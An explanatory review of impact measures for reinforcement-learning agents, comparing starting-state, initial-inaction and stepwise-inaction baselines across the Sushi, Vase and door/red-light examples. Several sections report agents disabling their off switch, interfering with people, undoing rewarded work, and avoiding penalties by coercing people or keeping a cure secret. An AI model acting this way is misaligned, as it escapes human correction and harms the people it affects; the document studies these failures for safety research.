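# Baselines and cumulative small side effects in impact measures for AI agents

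## What is an impact measure, and why does it need a baseline?

An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task does not require. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) call this the "do nothing else" part of the problem.

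Most research on impact measures is in reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does in one time step. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

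*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, knocking over the vase saves time and doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot will probably do it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

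A general penalty on change seems worth trying for two reasons. First, side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. Second, people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help. But this is true only on average. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other tasks, with no downside. The agent should do this, but a penalty on change would discourage it.

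### From a suggestion to a formula

Amodei and colleagues proposed an "impact regularizer", which in its simplest form penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one. They recognised that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes from every other source, including people. Their improved version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as having a robot stand in place.

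Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed a more abstract version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task score. They measured R against a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world well defined, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire with a tiny chance of failure, and compared the likely future if the signal arrived with the likely future if it didn't.

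Every act moves some particles, so a comparison in full detail would always show a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore proposed comparing millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, brought the idea down to something that a program can compute in a small simulated world. They also separated choices that earlier proposals had run together. At time step t the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, the world moves to state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives

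r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, r, is the reward for the task. The state s′ is the *baseline*, the state of the world that the actual state is compared with. The *deviation measure* d is a function that computes how far the actual state is from the baseline. The *scale* β (λ or μ in other papers) converts that number into lost reward.

Two examples show what the formula has to achieve. In the first, the agent must get from A to B quickly, but a vase stands in the shortest path. In the second, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. A penalty can outweigh the benefit of saving time by walking through the vase and still be smaller than the reward for the omelette.

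### The baseline

A penalty on change needs a baseline because the world changes by itself. Suppose a resident drops a cup while the robot is crossing the room. If the baseline is the room as it was when the robot started, the broken cup counts as a deviation, although the robot never touched it. If the baseline is a prediction of the same room with an idle robot, the cup is broken in both and doesn't count. If the robot also breaks a vase, only the vase counts as a deviation from this second baseline.

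The size of an agent's impact depends partly on what other people would have done. In the omelette example, if the cook would have broken the same eggs anyway, the prediction for an idle robot also contains broken eggs, so the robot can break them without penalty. If nobody else was going to cook, breaking them counts as a deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. A poor choice of baseline can give the agent an incentive to block other people's changes (interference) or to undo its own work (offsetting).

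*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring an agent's impact, not as a standard for judging its performance. If the baseline is a robot that does nothing, an agent that matches it exactly receives no penalty but usually doesn't complete its task.

### The deviation measure

One natural measure is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, but it reaches its maximum too early. An agent that has broken one vase can never return to that state, so it receives the maximum penalty of 1, the same as for breaking a hundred. Once it has broken the first, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the other ninety-nine.

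Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down into a corner is the shorter route but leaves the box permanently stuck. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Strictly speaking, neither push is reversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so both receive the maximum penalty. The agent took the shorter route and trapped the box with every baseline they tested.

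Their remedy is *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N states x

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it cannot. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

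Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the current state and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so d = 1/2. If it also breaks the second vase, it can reach only one state, and d = 3/4. In a finer version, the reachability R of a state shrinks by a factor γ for each step needed to reach it. The value of d for one broken vase is then (1 + γ)/4, which is just under 1/2 when γ is close to 1.

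With this measure, the agent pushed the box to the right. However, the program has to compute reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is not tractable in anything more complex than a grid world. The plain average also weights every state equally, although people care about some states far more than others.

Alexander Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from a different idea of impact, as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact, because whoever makes it can still do many other things. Turning the planet into paperclips has a great deal, because the energy is gone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed this into a method that they tested in grid worlds. The quantity at its centre is *attainable utility*, how well the agent could achieve a given goal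 from a given state. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the deviation measure built on it is

d(s; s′) = (1/M) · Σ |V(s′, g) − V(s, g)|, summed over M goals g

where V(s, g) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal g starting from s. The goals are auxiliary: the agent does not pursue them, and they serve only to register change.

In an example with invented numbers, breaking the vase affects the values of three goals. The value of putting flowers in the vase falls from 0.8 to 0. The value of reaching the far wall stays at 0.8. The value of collecting shards rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the agent no longer has to break the vase first. The sizes of the changes are 0.8, 0 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3.

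Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses, so the gain in shard-collecting adds to the penalty. They count gains because an agent that evades shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize the evasion. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people would welcome.

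The auxiliary goals do not need to be well chosen. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their small test worlds.

In this plain form, neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with a chemical plant whose controller is penalized in proportion to the mass of waste it produces. The controller will favour the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Designers can build their values into the auxiliary goals, but then they have to specify what matters, which they hoped to avoid.

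### The scale

Whether the agent behaves as the designer wants depends on the value of β. Suppose that walking round the vase loses the agent 2 points through delay, that breaking it gives d = 1/2, and that the penalty applies once. The agent will walk round if β/2 is more than 2, so β must exceed 4. Suppose that breaking the eggs also gives d = 1/2 and that the omelette earns 50 points. The agent will cook if β/2 is less than 50, so β must stay below 100. Any value between 4 and 100 therefore gives the behaviour the designer wants. If the omelette earns only 1 point, however, cooking requires β below 2 and saving the vase still requires β above 4, so no value achieves both. The formula does not include which breakage the designer intended, and distinguishes the two only by how much reward depends on each.

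The usual advice is to start with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until useful behaviour appears. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this is safe. The designer might lower β in a million small steps while the agent stays idle, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. They also thought a useful range might not exist in some cases.

The search is easy in the grid worlds, where Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. No such score exists outside a test environment, and if one did, the designer could train on it directly.

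Turner and colleagues made the scale easier to interpret by dividing the penalty by the total the agent could attain across all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing. In their worlds, reaching the goal square ends the episode and brings every auxiliary value to zero, so the divided penalty is exactly 1. A task reward of 1 then becomes 1 minus the scale, so the agent never finishes if the scale is above 1. *RLVP* (2026), which studies a different kind of penalty, reports that in the extreme case of a penalty with no task reward, success at the task fell to zero in every training run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) works with attainable utility and adjusts the scale while the system is running, using statistical methods that bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

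### Two problems

Two problems remain whatever the scale. The first is choosing a baseline to compare the actual world with, since each baseline gives the agent different incentives. The second is adding up effects that each look minor. A broken vase is a single, visible event, but most of an agent's effects on a room are smaller, such as a scuffed floor or a chair out of place.

Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that a version of the second problem can arise with several AIs. A series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, even if none did alone. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, but called this a patch rather than a solution.

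A single agent on a long task can run into the same problem. The May 2026 update of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which rates AI agents by how long their tasks take human experts, reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These times measure difficulty rather than the number of actions, but METR's agents do take many steps in a run, and longer tasks leave room for more. If an agent takes two thousand actions, each with a deviation of 0.0005, a rule that adds the deviations gives a total of 1, twice the figure for the first broken vase, while a rule that ignores any effect below 0.001 gives a total of 0.

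## What happens when change is measured from the start, from inaction, or from the last step?

Suppose a robot works in a room where a candle is burning. The candle is 10 cm tall when the robot starts and loses 1 cm every time step. With its second action, the robot pushes a chair from the middle of the room to the wall, and it moves nothing else. After five steps, the candle is 5 cm tall. How much of the change in the room counts as the robot's impact depends on the baseline.

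### The three baselines

Write I(s) for the state that follows from s if the agent takes a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step. The three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues compare are then:

- the *starting-state baseline*, s′ₜ = s₀
- the *initial inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), which is the result of t no-ops in a row from the starting state
- the *stepwise inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁), which keeps all the agent's real actions except the latest and puts a no-op in its place

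After five steps, the three baselines for the room look like this:

| Baseline | Candle | Chair | What differs from the real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 cm | middle | candle and chair |
| Initial inaction | 5 cm | middle | chair |
| Stepwise inaction | 5 cm | wall | nothing |

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the moved chair counts as a deviation only at step 2, when the robot pushes it. From step 3 onwards, the chair is against the wall in the baseline too. The agent receives a penalty at every time step, so the choice of baseline changes the total. If a moved chair is a deviation of 0.1 and the robot runs for 20 steps, the chair adds 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 to the total penalty with the initial inaction baseline and 0.1 with the stepwise one (before multiplying by β).

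Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline carries an assumption about why the world is in good order. Measuring from the starting state assumes that someone had arranged the world well before the agent arrived. This is reasonable for a tidy room but not for a clock, because any movement of its hands would count as a deviation. Measuring from initial inaction assumes that the processes already under way would arrange things well if the agent never acted. Measuring from stepwise inaction assumes that those processes, including people, keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

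"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy of constant no-ops, where a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein compared with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. These baselines can differ, since a robot standing idle in a corridor still blocks it. In 2018, Alexander Turner argued that if an expensive new system did nothing, its designers would probably decide that it had failed and build another one. An accurate prediction for the idle agent would have to include whatever the replacement did, but people who imagine the world without the agent usually picture everyone carrying on as before.

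The stepwise baseline needs less guesswork of this kind. Naiff and Goel, who discuss a close relative of it called the "future inaction baseline", observe that the agent only has to predict what follows from the present state. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent has to estimate what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start, and that period grows as the agent runs.

### Sushi

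Krakovna and colleagues built two small grid worlds, each with one object on a conveyor belt, to show how the first two baselines go wrong.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right, towards a hungry person, after every action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, the person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode (one run of the task). It can get there by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or by going through the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to touch the dish.

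The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating the dish, as a simplified version of the world shows. If we ignore the agent's own position, the dish has three possible conditions (on the belt, off the belt, eaten), and the agent can move an uneaten dish on or off the belt. All three conditions are reachable at the start, but only one is reachable once the person has eaten the dish. The relative reachability measure, which averages the loss of reachable states, gives d = 2/3 for this. If the agent takes the dish off the belt instead, all three conditions remain reachable and d = 0. The agent therefore gets a lower penalty for taking the dish away than for letting the person eat it.

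This is called *interference*. The agent is penalized for every irreversible change in the room, whoever makes it, so it prevents the ones it can. It has no goal concerning the sushi or the person.

With the initial inaction baseline, the person is also predicted to eat the dish if the agent stays idle, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it alone. Whether it is penalized for taking the dish away depends on the deviation measure. In the simplified version, an agent that saves the dish can reach two conditions that it can't reach in the baseline, which is a gain. A measure that counts only losses gives d = 0, and one that also counts gains gives 2/3. So the baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but discouraging interference here requires a measure that also counts gains.

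### Vase

The second world has the same machinery with a vase on the belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the designer wants the agent to save it. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects the 50 points. It then puts the vase back on the belt, which carries it to the end, where it breaks.

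This happens because the vase breaks in the prediction for an idle agent. From then on, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. It can stop the penalties by breaking the vase, so that the real world matches the prediction. This is called *offsetting*, and here the agent undoes the effect it was rewarded for. Turner and colleagues describe the same failure in a robot that rescues wrongly discarded items from disposal, collects its reward and then throws them away.

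Adjusting the scale β does not help. In the omelette example, a large reward could outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs because the agent had to accept the penalty to get the reward. In the Vase world, the agent gets the reward before it puts the vase back and cannot lose that reward afterwards, so any penalty for the intact vase, however small, is enough to make the agent put it back.

The penalty can be very small. Suppose the three conditions are the same as before, with "broken" in place of "eaten", and we use the finer version of relative reachability, with its factor γ for each step. The vase is already broken in the baseline, while in the real room the agent would need, say, three steps to break it. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of "broken" is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 instead of 1, and the average loss over the three conditions is about 0.01. The agent gives up nothing by avoiding this penalty,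 so it breaks the vase.

The penalty disappears if only losses of reachability count and γ = 1, which means that the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. After saving the vase, the agent could still break it, so no state has become unreachable and the agent has no penalty to offset.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive in another way. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it also collects the reward. At the next step the baseline contains a rescued vase, so keeping it safe adds no penalty and putting it back would count as a new deviation. If the robot in the chair example returns the chair to the middle of the room at step 3, its total penalty falls from 1.9 to 0.1 with the initial inaction baseline, but rises from 0.1 to 0.2 with the stepwise baseline because moving the chair back is a second change.

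The stepwise baseline alone can miss delayed effects. The vase is still whole when the agent puts it back on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare *inaction rollouts*, predictions of what follows if the agent does nothing from each of the two states. Catching delayed effects this way has drawbacks, which Krakovna discusses under her forum name, Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

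The Sushi and Vase worlds are nearly identical. In each, a belt is carrying an object to its destruction and the agent can lift it off. Doing so is wrong in Sushi and right in Vase only because of what the designer wants. A starting-state baseline favours saving the object in both worlds, so it fails in Sushi and does well in Vase.

### The experiment

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects them as it gains experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Over the first 9,000, the share of actions chosen at random for exploration fell steadily from 100% to zero. In the last 1,000, the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

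They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: *unreachability* (the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state), relative reachability, and attainable utility. They also varied whether distant states count for less (γ = 0.99, "discounted") or not (γ = 1, "undiscounted"), and whether only losses count ("truncation") or gains as well ("absolute"). They left out undiscounted attainable utility because training didn't converge. That gave eight variants for each baseline, or 24 in all.

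For each combination, the researchers chose the β with the highest hidden score, averaged over the last 100 episodes. The score is scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. An agent that scores 0 therefore failed even at the best β they tried.

All eight variants did well in both worlds with the stepwise inaction baseline. All eight also did well with the starting-state baseline in Vase and with the initial inaction baseline in Sushi. The failures were confined to the other two pairings:

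| Deviation measure | Starting state in Sushi | Initial inaction in Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | no interference | offsets |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | no interference | no offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncation | interferes | offsets |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | interferes | offsets |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncation | interferes | no offsetting |
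| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | interferes | offsets |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncation | interferes | mixed |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | interferes | offsets |

Agents with no penalty at all scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. A score of 0 is thus far worse than having no impact measure. These worlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour that wasn't there before. They can't show that a penalty prevents damage, because an ordinary agent does little damage in them. (The Box world, in which a careless agent traps a box in a corner, serves that purpose.)

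The exceptions in the table have different causes. Unreachability avoids interference in Sushi only because the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and has no influence on the agent's choices. The same defect makes the measure treat a hundred broken vases like one. The mixed result for attainable utility with truncation surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who attributed it to incomplete training.

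Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation avoids offsetting because it penalizes only irreversible changes, and rescuing the vase is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues rank it, with the initial inaction baseline, among the best combinations they tested. But it would not penalize a robot for rearranging all the furniture in a house, as long as somebody could put it back. A designer who wants to penalize reversible changes too has to use the stepwise baseline.

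The other drawback appeared in a test where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under truncated relative reachability, discounted or not, but not under the absolute versions. The truncated combination passes the Vase test because it counts only losses, and it fails this test for the same reason, since an agent that stays switched on loses nothing. In another grid world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, the versions no longer differed. Krakovna and colleagues report no stepwise results for the off switch, because the test includes chance events and their way of computing rollouts assumes there are none.

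### A second set of tests

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different agents, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and kept the penalty scale fixed at 0.67. One of their worlds had the vase on the belt. In another, a pallet was moving towards a person and the agent could block it on the way to its goal.

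The version with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The version with an initial inaction baseline rescued the vase and put it back, and so did a relative reachability agent with the same baseline. The version with the stepwise baseline avoided both failures and was the only agent to pass all five tests. The two experiments are not fully independent, because both use the vase world, but the same two failures appeared under learning and under planning, and with both deviation measures.

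The two groups got different results for the off switch. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. In those by Turner and colleagues, the starting-state agent disabled it unless the scale was above 1. The scale may fully explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tuned β for each penalty and Turner and colleagues did not. If so, the starting-state result depends on a setting that a designer outside the laboratory would have to guess.

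The two experiments provide little evidence about how hard these baselines would be to compute elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator for the outcomes of no-ops, and left learning those outcomes to later work. An office is harder to predict than a conveyor belt, and an agent that wrongly predicts what would have happened without it will be penalized for the wrong things. The researchers call their worlds simplistic, and describe avoiding these failures as "a bare minimum" for an agent that is to be both safe and useful. I therefore think the results are good evidence against the first two baselines in a changing world, but much weaker evidence for the third.

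### Clinginess

The person in the Sushi world eats whatever arrives and never responds to the agent's actions. Real people do respond, which causes problems even for baselines that pass the Sushi test.

Turner called an agent *clingy* if it avoids having effects itself and also stops people from having them. The starting-state agent that takes the sushi is a clear example, but an agent with an initial inaction baseline can be clingy too. Suppose it pushes a vase to one side, where a person can now reach it, and the person breaks it. The person could not have done this if the agent had been idle, so the broken vase counts as the agent's deviation. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from doing anything new in response to its work.

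Krakovna gives the example of an agent that deflects an asteroid. If the agent had done nothing, the asteroid would have ended human activity. Everything people do afterwards is therefore a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent has an incentive to stop it.

Holding an agent responsible only for what it does itself is hard to make precise, as Turner's example of a forest fire shows. An agent could light the fire, persuade someone to light it, say something that predictably provokes someone into lighting it, set off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it, or cause it through a tiny disturbance that nobody could trace. People hold each other less responsible as the list goes on, largely because they can't foresee the later cases. An agent with perfect foresight would foresee the fire in every case, so foreseeability wouldn't distinguish them.

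Turner tried to construct a rule that separates the agent's effects from other people's. At each step of its plan, the agent simulates stopping just after that step and stopping just before it. The rule penalizes an effect if it appears only in the first simulation and also occurs, at the same time, when the agent carries out the whole plan. The second condition deals with cases like pushing a vase off a table and catching it. The vase would break if the agent stopped after the push, but it doesn't break when the agent completes the plan, so the rule doesn't penalize the agent for breaking it.

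According to Turner, this rule prevents clinginess because the agent is no longer penalized for what other people do. But the agent can then avoid the penalty by getting other people to do its damage, through threats or more direct coercion, which Turner later called scapegoating. He could find no way, without bringing in human values, to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which a person happens to choose to break one.

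He concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is held responsible for everything that follows from its actions, which gives it a reason to keep people from acting. At the other, it is responsible only for what it does itself, which is safe only if it would never use people as tools. He thought any solution might involve something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

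Krakovna agreed that the incentive to manipulate people was potentially very bad, but doubted the other half of the dilemma because keeping people from acting is itself a large effect on the world. An agent penalized for people's reactions might therefore incur a smaller penalty by not unduly influencing them in the first place, which would be welcome. She suggested that the real conflict might be between offsetting and manipulation: the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but allows manipulation, and the initial inaction baseline does the reverse. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

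In a later exchange, Krakovna distinguished clinginess after the fact from clinginess in advance. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, people's reactions to an action become part of the baseline once the agent has taken it, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing them afterwards. But while the agent is still deciding, the rollouts include those reactions, so the agent will prefer actions that people react to less. She considered this desirable because it also discourages the agent from causing harm through other people. Turner accepted that a reasonable person could apply such a preference well, but worried that an agent might restrict people's reactions in advance as much as it could.

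No experiment has settled this, and the Sushi and pallet worlds can't, because nobody in them reacts. Krakovna's argument seems strongest where restricting people disrupts what they would have done anyway. An agent that locks its colleagues out of the building changes their day a great deal and is penalized for it. The argument is weaker where the agent can prevent a reaction without disturbing anything else. Suppose an agent earns its reward when it finds a cure for cancer. Announcing the cure would lead to millions of recoveries, all of which count as deviations from the baseline. If the agent keeps the cure secret, everyone's life goes on as it would have, and the penalty is close to zero.

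## How can a baseline catch delayed effects without making the agent undo its work?

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building, and the vase takes three time steps to reach the pavement. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with a no-op. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air in the real world and in the agent's hand in the baseline, but it is intact in both. By the time it lands, the agent's latest action is something else, and replacing that action with a no-op would not have stopped the fall. The vase therefore breaks in the baseline too, so the breakage never counts as a deviation.

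Some deviation measures detect part of this harm early. If nothing can catch the vase, relative reachability falls as soon as the agent lets go, because the agent can no longer reach any state where it holds the vase again. A vase on a conveyor belt is a harder case because the agent can still lift it off, so it hasn't lost any options yet.

### Inaction rollouts

To catch delayed effects, the program can compare inaction rollouts (predictions of what happens if the agent stays idle) as well as present states. It makes one rollout from the real state and another from the baseline state. The dropped vase hits the pavement in the first rollout and stays in the agent's hand in the second. The program penalizes the agent for this difference when the agent lets go of the vase.

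Krakovna and colleagues build this into the deviation measure. Let V(s) be any quantity that the measure tracks, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from s, and let I(s) be the state that follows s after a no-op. They replace V(s) with its *rollout value*:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + …]

This is a weighted average over the whole prediction, in which nearer moments count for more. Suppose the agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on a belt, where it will break three steps later. Let V be 1 while the agent could still put flowers in the vase and 0 once it is broken. In the baseline the vase stays on the shelf, so RV = 1. In the real world RV = 1 − γ³. The difference is γ³, or 0.97 if γ = 0.99. Comparing only the present states would give 0, because the vase is not broken yet.

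The weighting makes harm count for less the later it happens. With the same γ, a vase that will break in 100 steps adds 0.37 to the deviation, and one that will break in 1,000 steps adds less than 0.0001. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which is simpler to compute but misses any harm after that moment.

Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent will never act again. An agent considering a jump cannot include its own landing in the prediction, so the jump looks like a fall. They suggest predicting with the agent's actual policy instead.

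### The door and the red light

A rollout penalizes the agent when it sets a harm in motion, and doesn't remove the penalty if the agent then prevents the harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to go to the store and must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

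With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for opening the door because the rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase while the agent stands outside. Once the agent is outside, a no-op leaves the door open and the vase breaks by default, so walking away adds no penalty. The initial inaction baseline compares the real house with one that nobody has left, where the vase stays whole. Closing the door keeps the real house close to that baseline.

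Suppose reaching the store earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1 point and a broken vase brings a penalty of 20. The measure counts only losses, and the table leaves out the agent's own position and the discounting of later harm.

| What the agent does | Task score | Total with stepwise baseline and rollouts | Total with initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 48 | 28 | 28 |
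| Closes the door | 47 | 27 | 47 |

The stepwise agent leaves the door open to avoid losing one point. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door scores even worse, because an unbroken vase then deviates from the new default and adds a second penalty of 20.

In her 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna gives a more serious version. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed by default. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. In the rollout, the car hits the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized when it accelerates. After that, the car hits the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking takes time and may itself be penalized as a departure from the default. The initial inaction baseline instead uses a car that never left A for comparison, so the agent has a reason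 to stop at the light.

Changing the scale β does not help. If β is high enough, the agent never sets off. At a lower β, it sets off and drives through the light, because it has already incurred the penalty for the predicted collision. However large that penalty is, braking is never the better choice.

Predicting with the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would solve only part of this problem. An agent that was going to brake would no longer be penalized for accelerating. But once the car is moving, the baseline still replaces the next action with a no-op that carries the car through the light, so the agent has no reason to brake. An agent would do better if it could change the default beforehand, for example by fitting a spring that shuts the door or switching on an automatic brake, because the rollout would then no longer contain the harm.

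One reader asked whether the red-light example shows that an impact measure must include information about what matters to people, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is not. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, including the pigeon's flight. The deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight. Relative reachability and attainable utility do this to some extent, because killing a person removes more options than startling a bird.

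### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Closing the door, braking, and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are all forms of offsetting, because the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Agents with an initial inaction baseline put the vase back in this way in the Vase world. Krakovna distinguishes the cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and the draught was not part of what the designer wanted. But it lifted the vase off the belt because the designer wanted the vase to survive.

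The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive for either kind of offsetting, so the agent leaves the rescued vase intact but also leaves the door open. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive for both kinds, so the agent closes the door but also endangers the rescued vase. A starting-state baseline handles both cases because both vases were whole at the start, but it brings back the agent's incentive to interfere with other people.

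Krakovna's main proposal is to use the initial inaction baseline and change the task reward. In the Vase world, the agent received a single reward for the rescue. Suppose it instead earns 1 point for each step the vase is intact. Under the measure that gives a rescued vase a deviation of 2/3, the penalty for keeping the vase safe is 2β/3 per step, so the agent will keep it safe as long as β is below 1.5.

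She argues that this is a fair demand on the designer. Nobody can list everything an agent should not do, but saying which states count as success is part of describing the task.

If the designer can't write such a reward, the baseline can restart whenever the agent earns a reward. After the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the program predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, so the vase is safe in the new baseline. In the door example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store, so the baseline still starts with the door closed and the agent closes it. The program also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed harm.

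This works only if rewards are rare. Krakovna assumes the designer has added no extra rewards for partial progress. An agent that earns a point for every metre it drives would restart its baseline at nearly every step, and would then drive through the red light for the same reason as the stepwise agent.

There is also a technical difficulty. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends on the current state and action, and not on the history before them, which researchers call the *Markov property*. The stepwise baseline has this property, because the program can compute it from the previous state. The initial inaction baseline doesn't, because the program has to know how many steps have passed since the start. Krakovna suggests two ways round this:

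- The program can pick one state at random from the prediction for an idle agent, and use it as the baseline throughout.
- It can compute a single penalty at the start, by predicting the agent's policy and inaction for the same random number of steps and comparing the results.

The first is easier to compute but may bring back some interference. If the chosen state comes from before the person in the Sushi world eats the dish, the eaten dish counts as a deviation. The second needs a model of the consequences of every action, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of the consequences of doing nothing.

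Another suggestion in the discussion of her post was to compare both possible next states with the present one. Killing a pedestrian is a larger change from the present than braking, so the agent would brake. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change in what it can achieve.

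### Objections, and a causal proposal

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is done. One is that such a state can still contain harm. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept that harm. For example, raising the reward for an intact vase from 1 point per step to 10 makes the agent less likely to put the vase back on the conveyor belt, but also more willing to wreck the belt to save the vase.

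They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. A robot that collects litter earns a small reward for each piece, and the task is never complete.

Their remaining objection concerns shutdown. An agent that has already received a single reward loses nothing if someone switches it off, but one that receives 1 point per step over 20 steps loses 15 points if it is switched off after step 5. This adds to a weakness of the initial inaction baseline. In one of the earlier tests, agents that combined that baseline with a measure counting only losses disabled their off switch.

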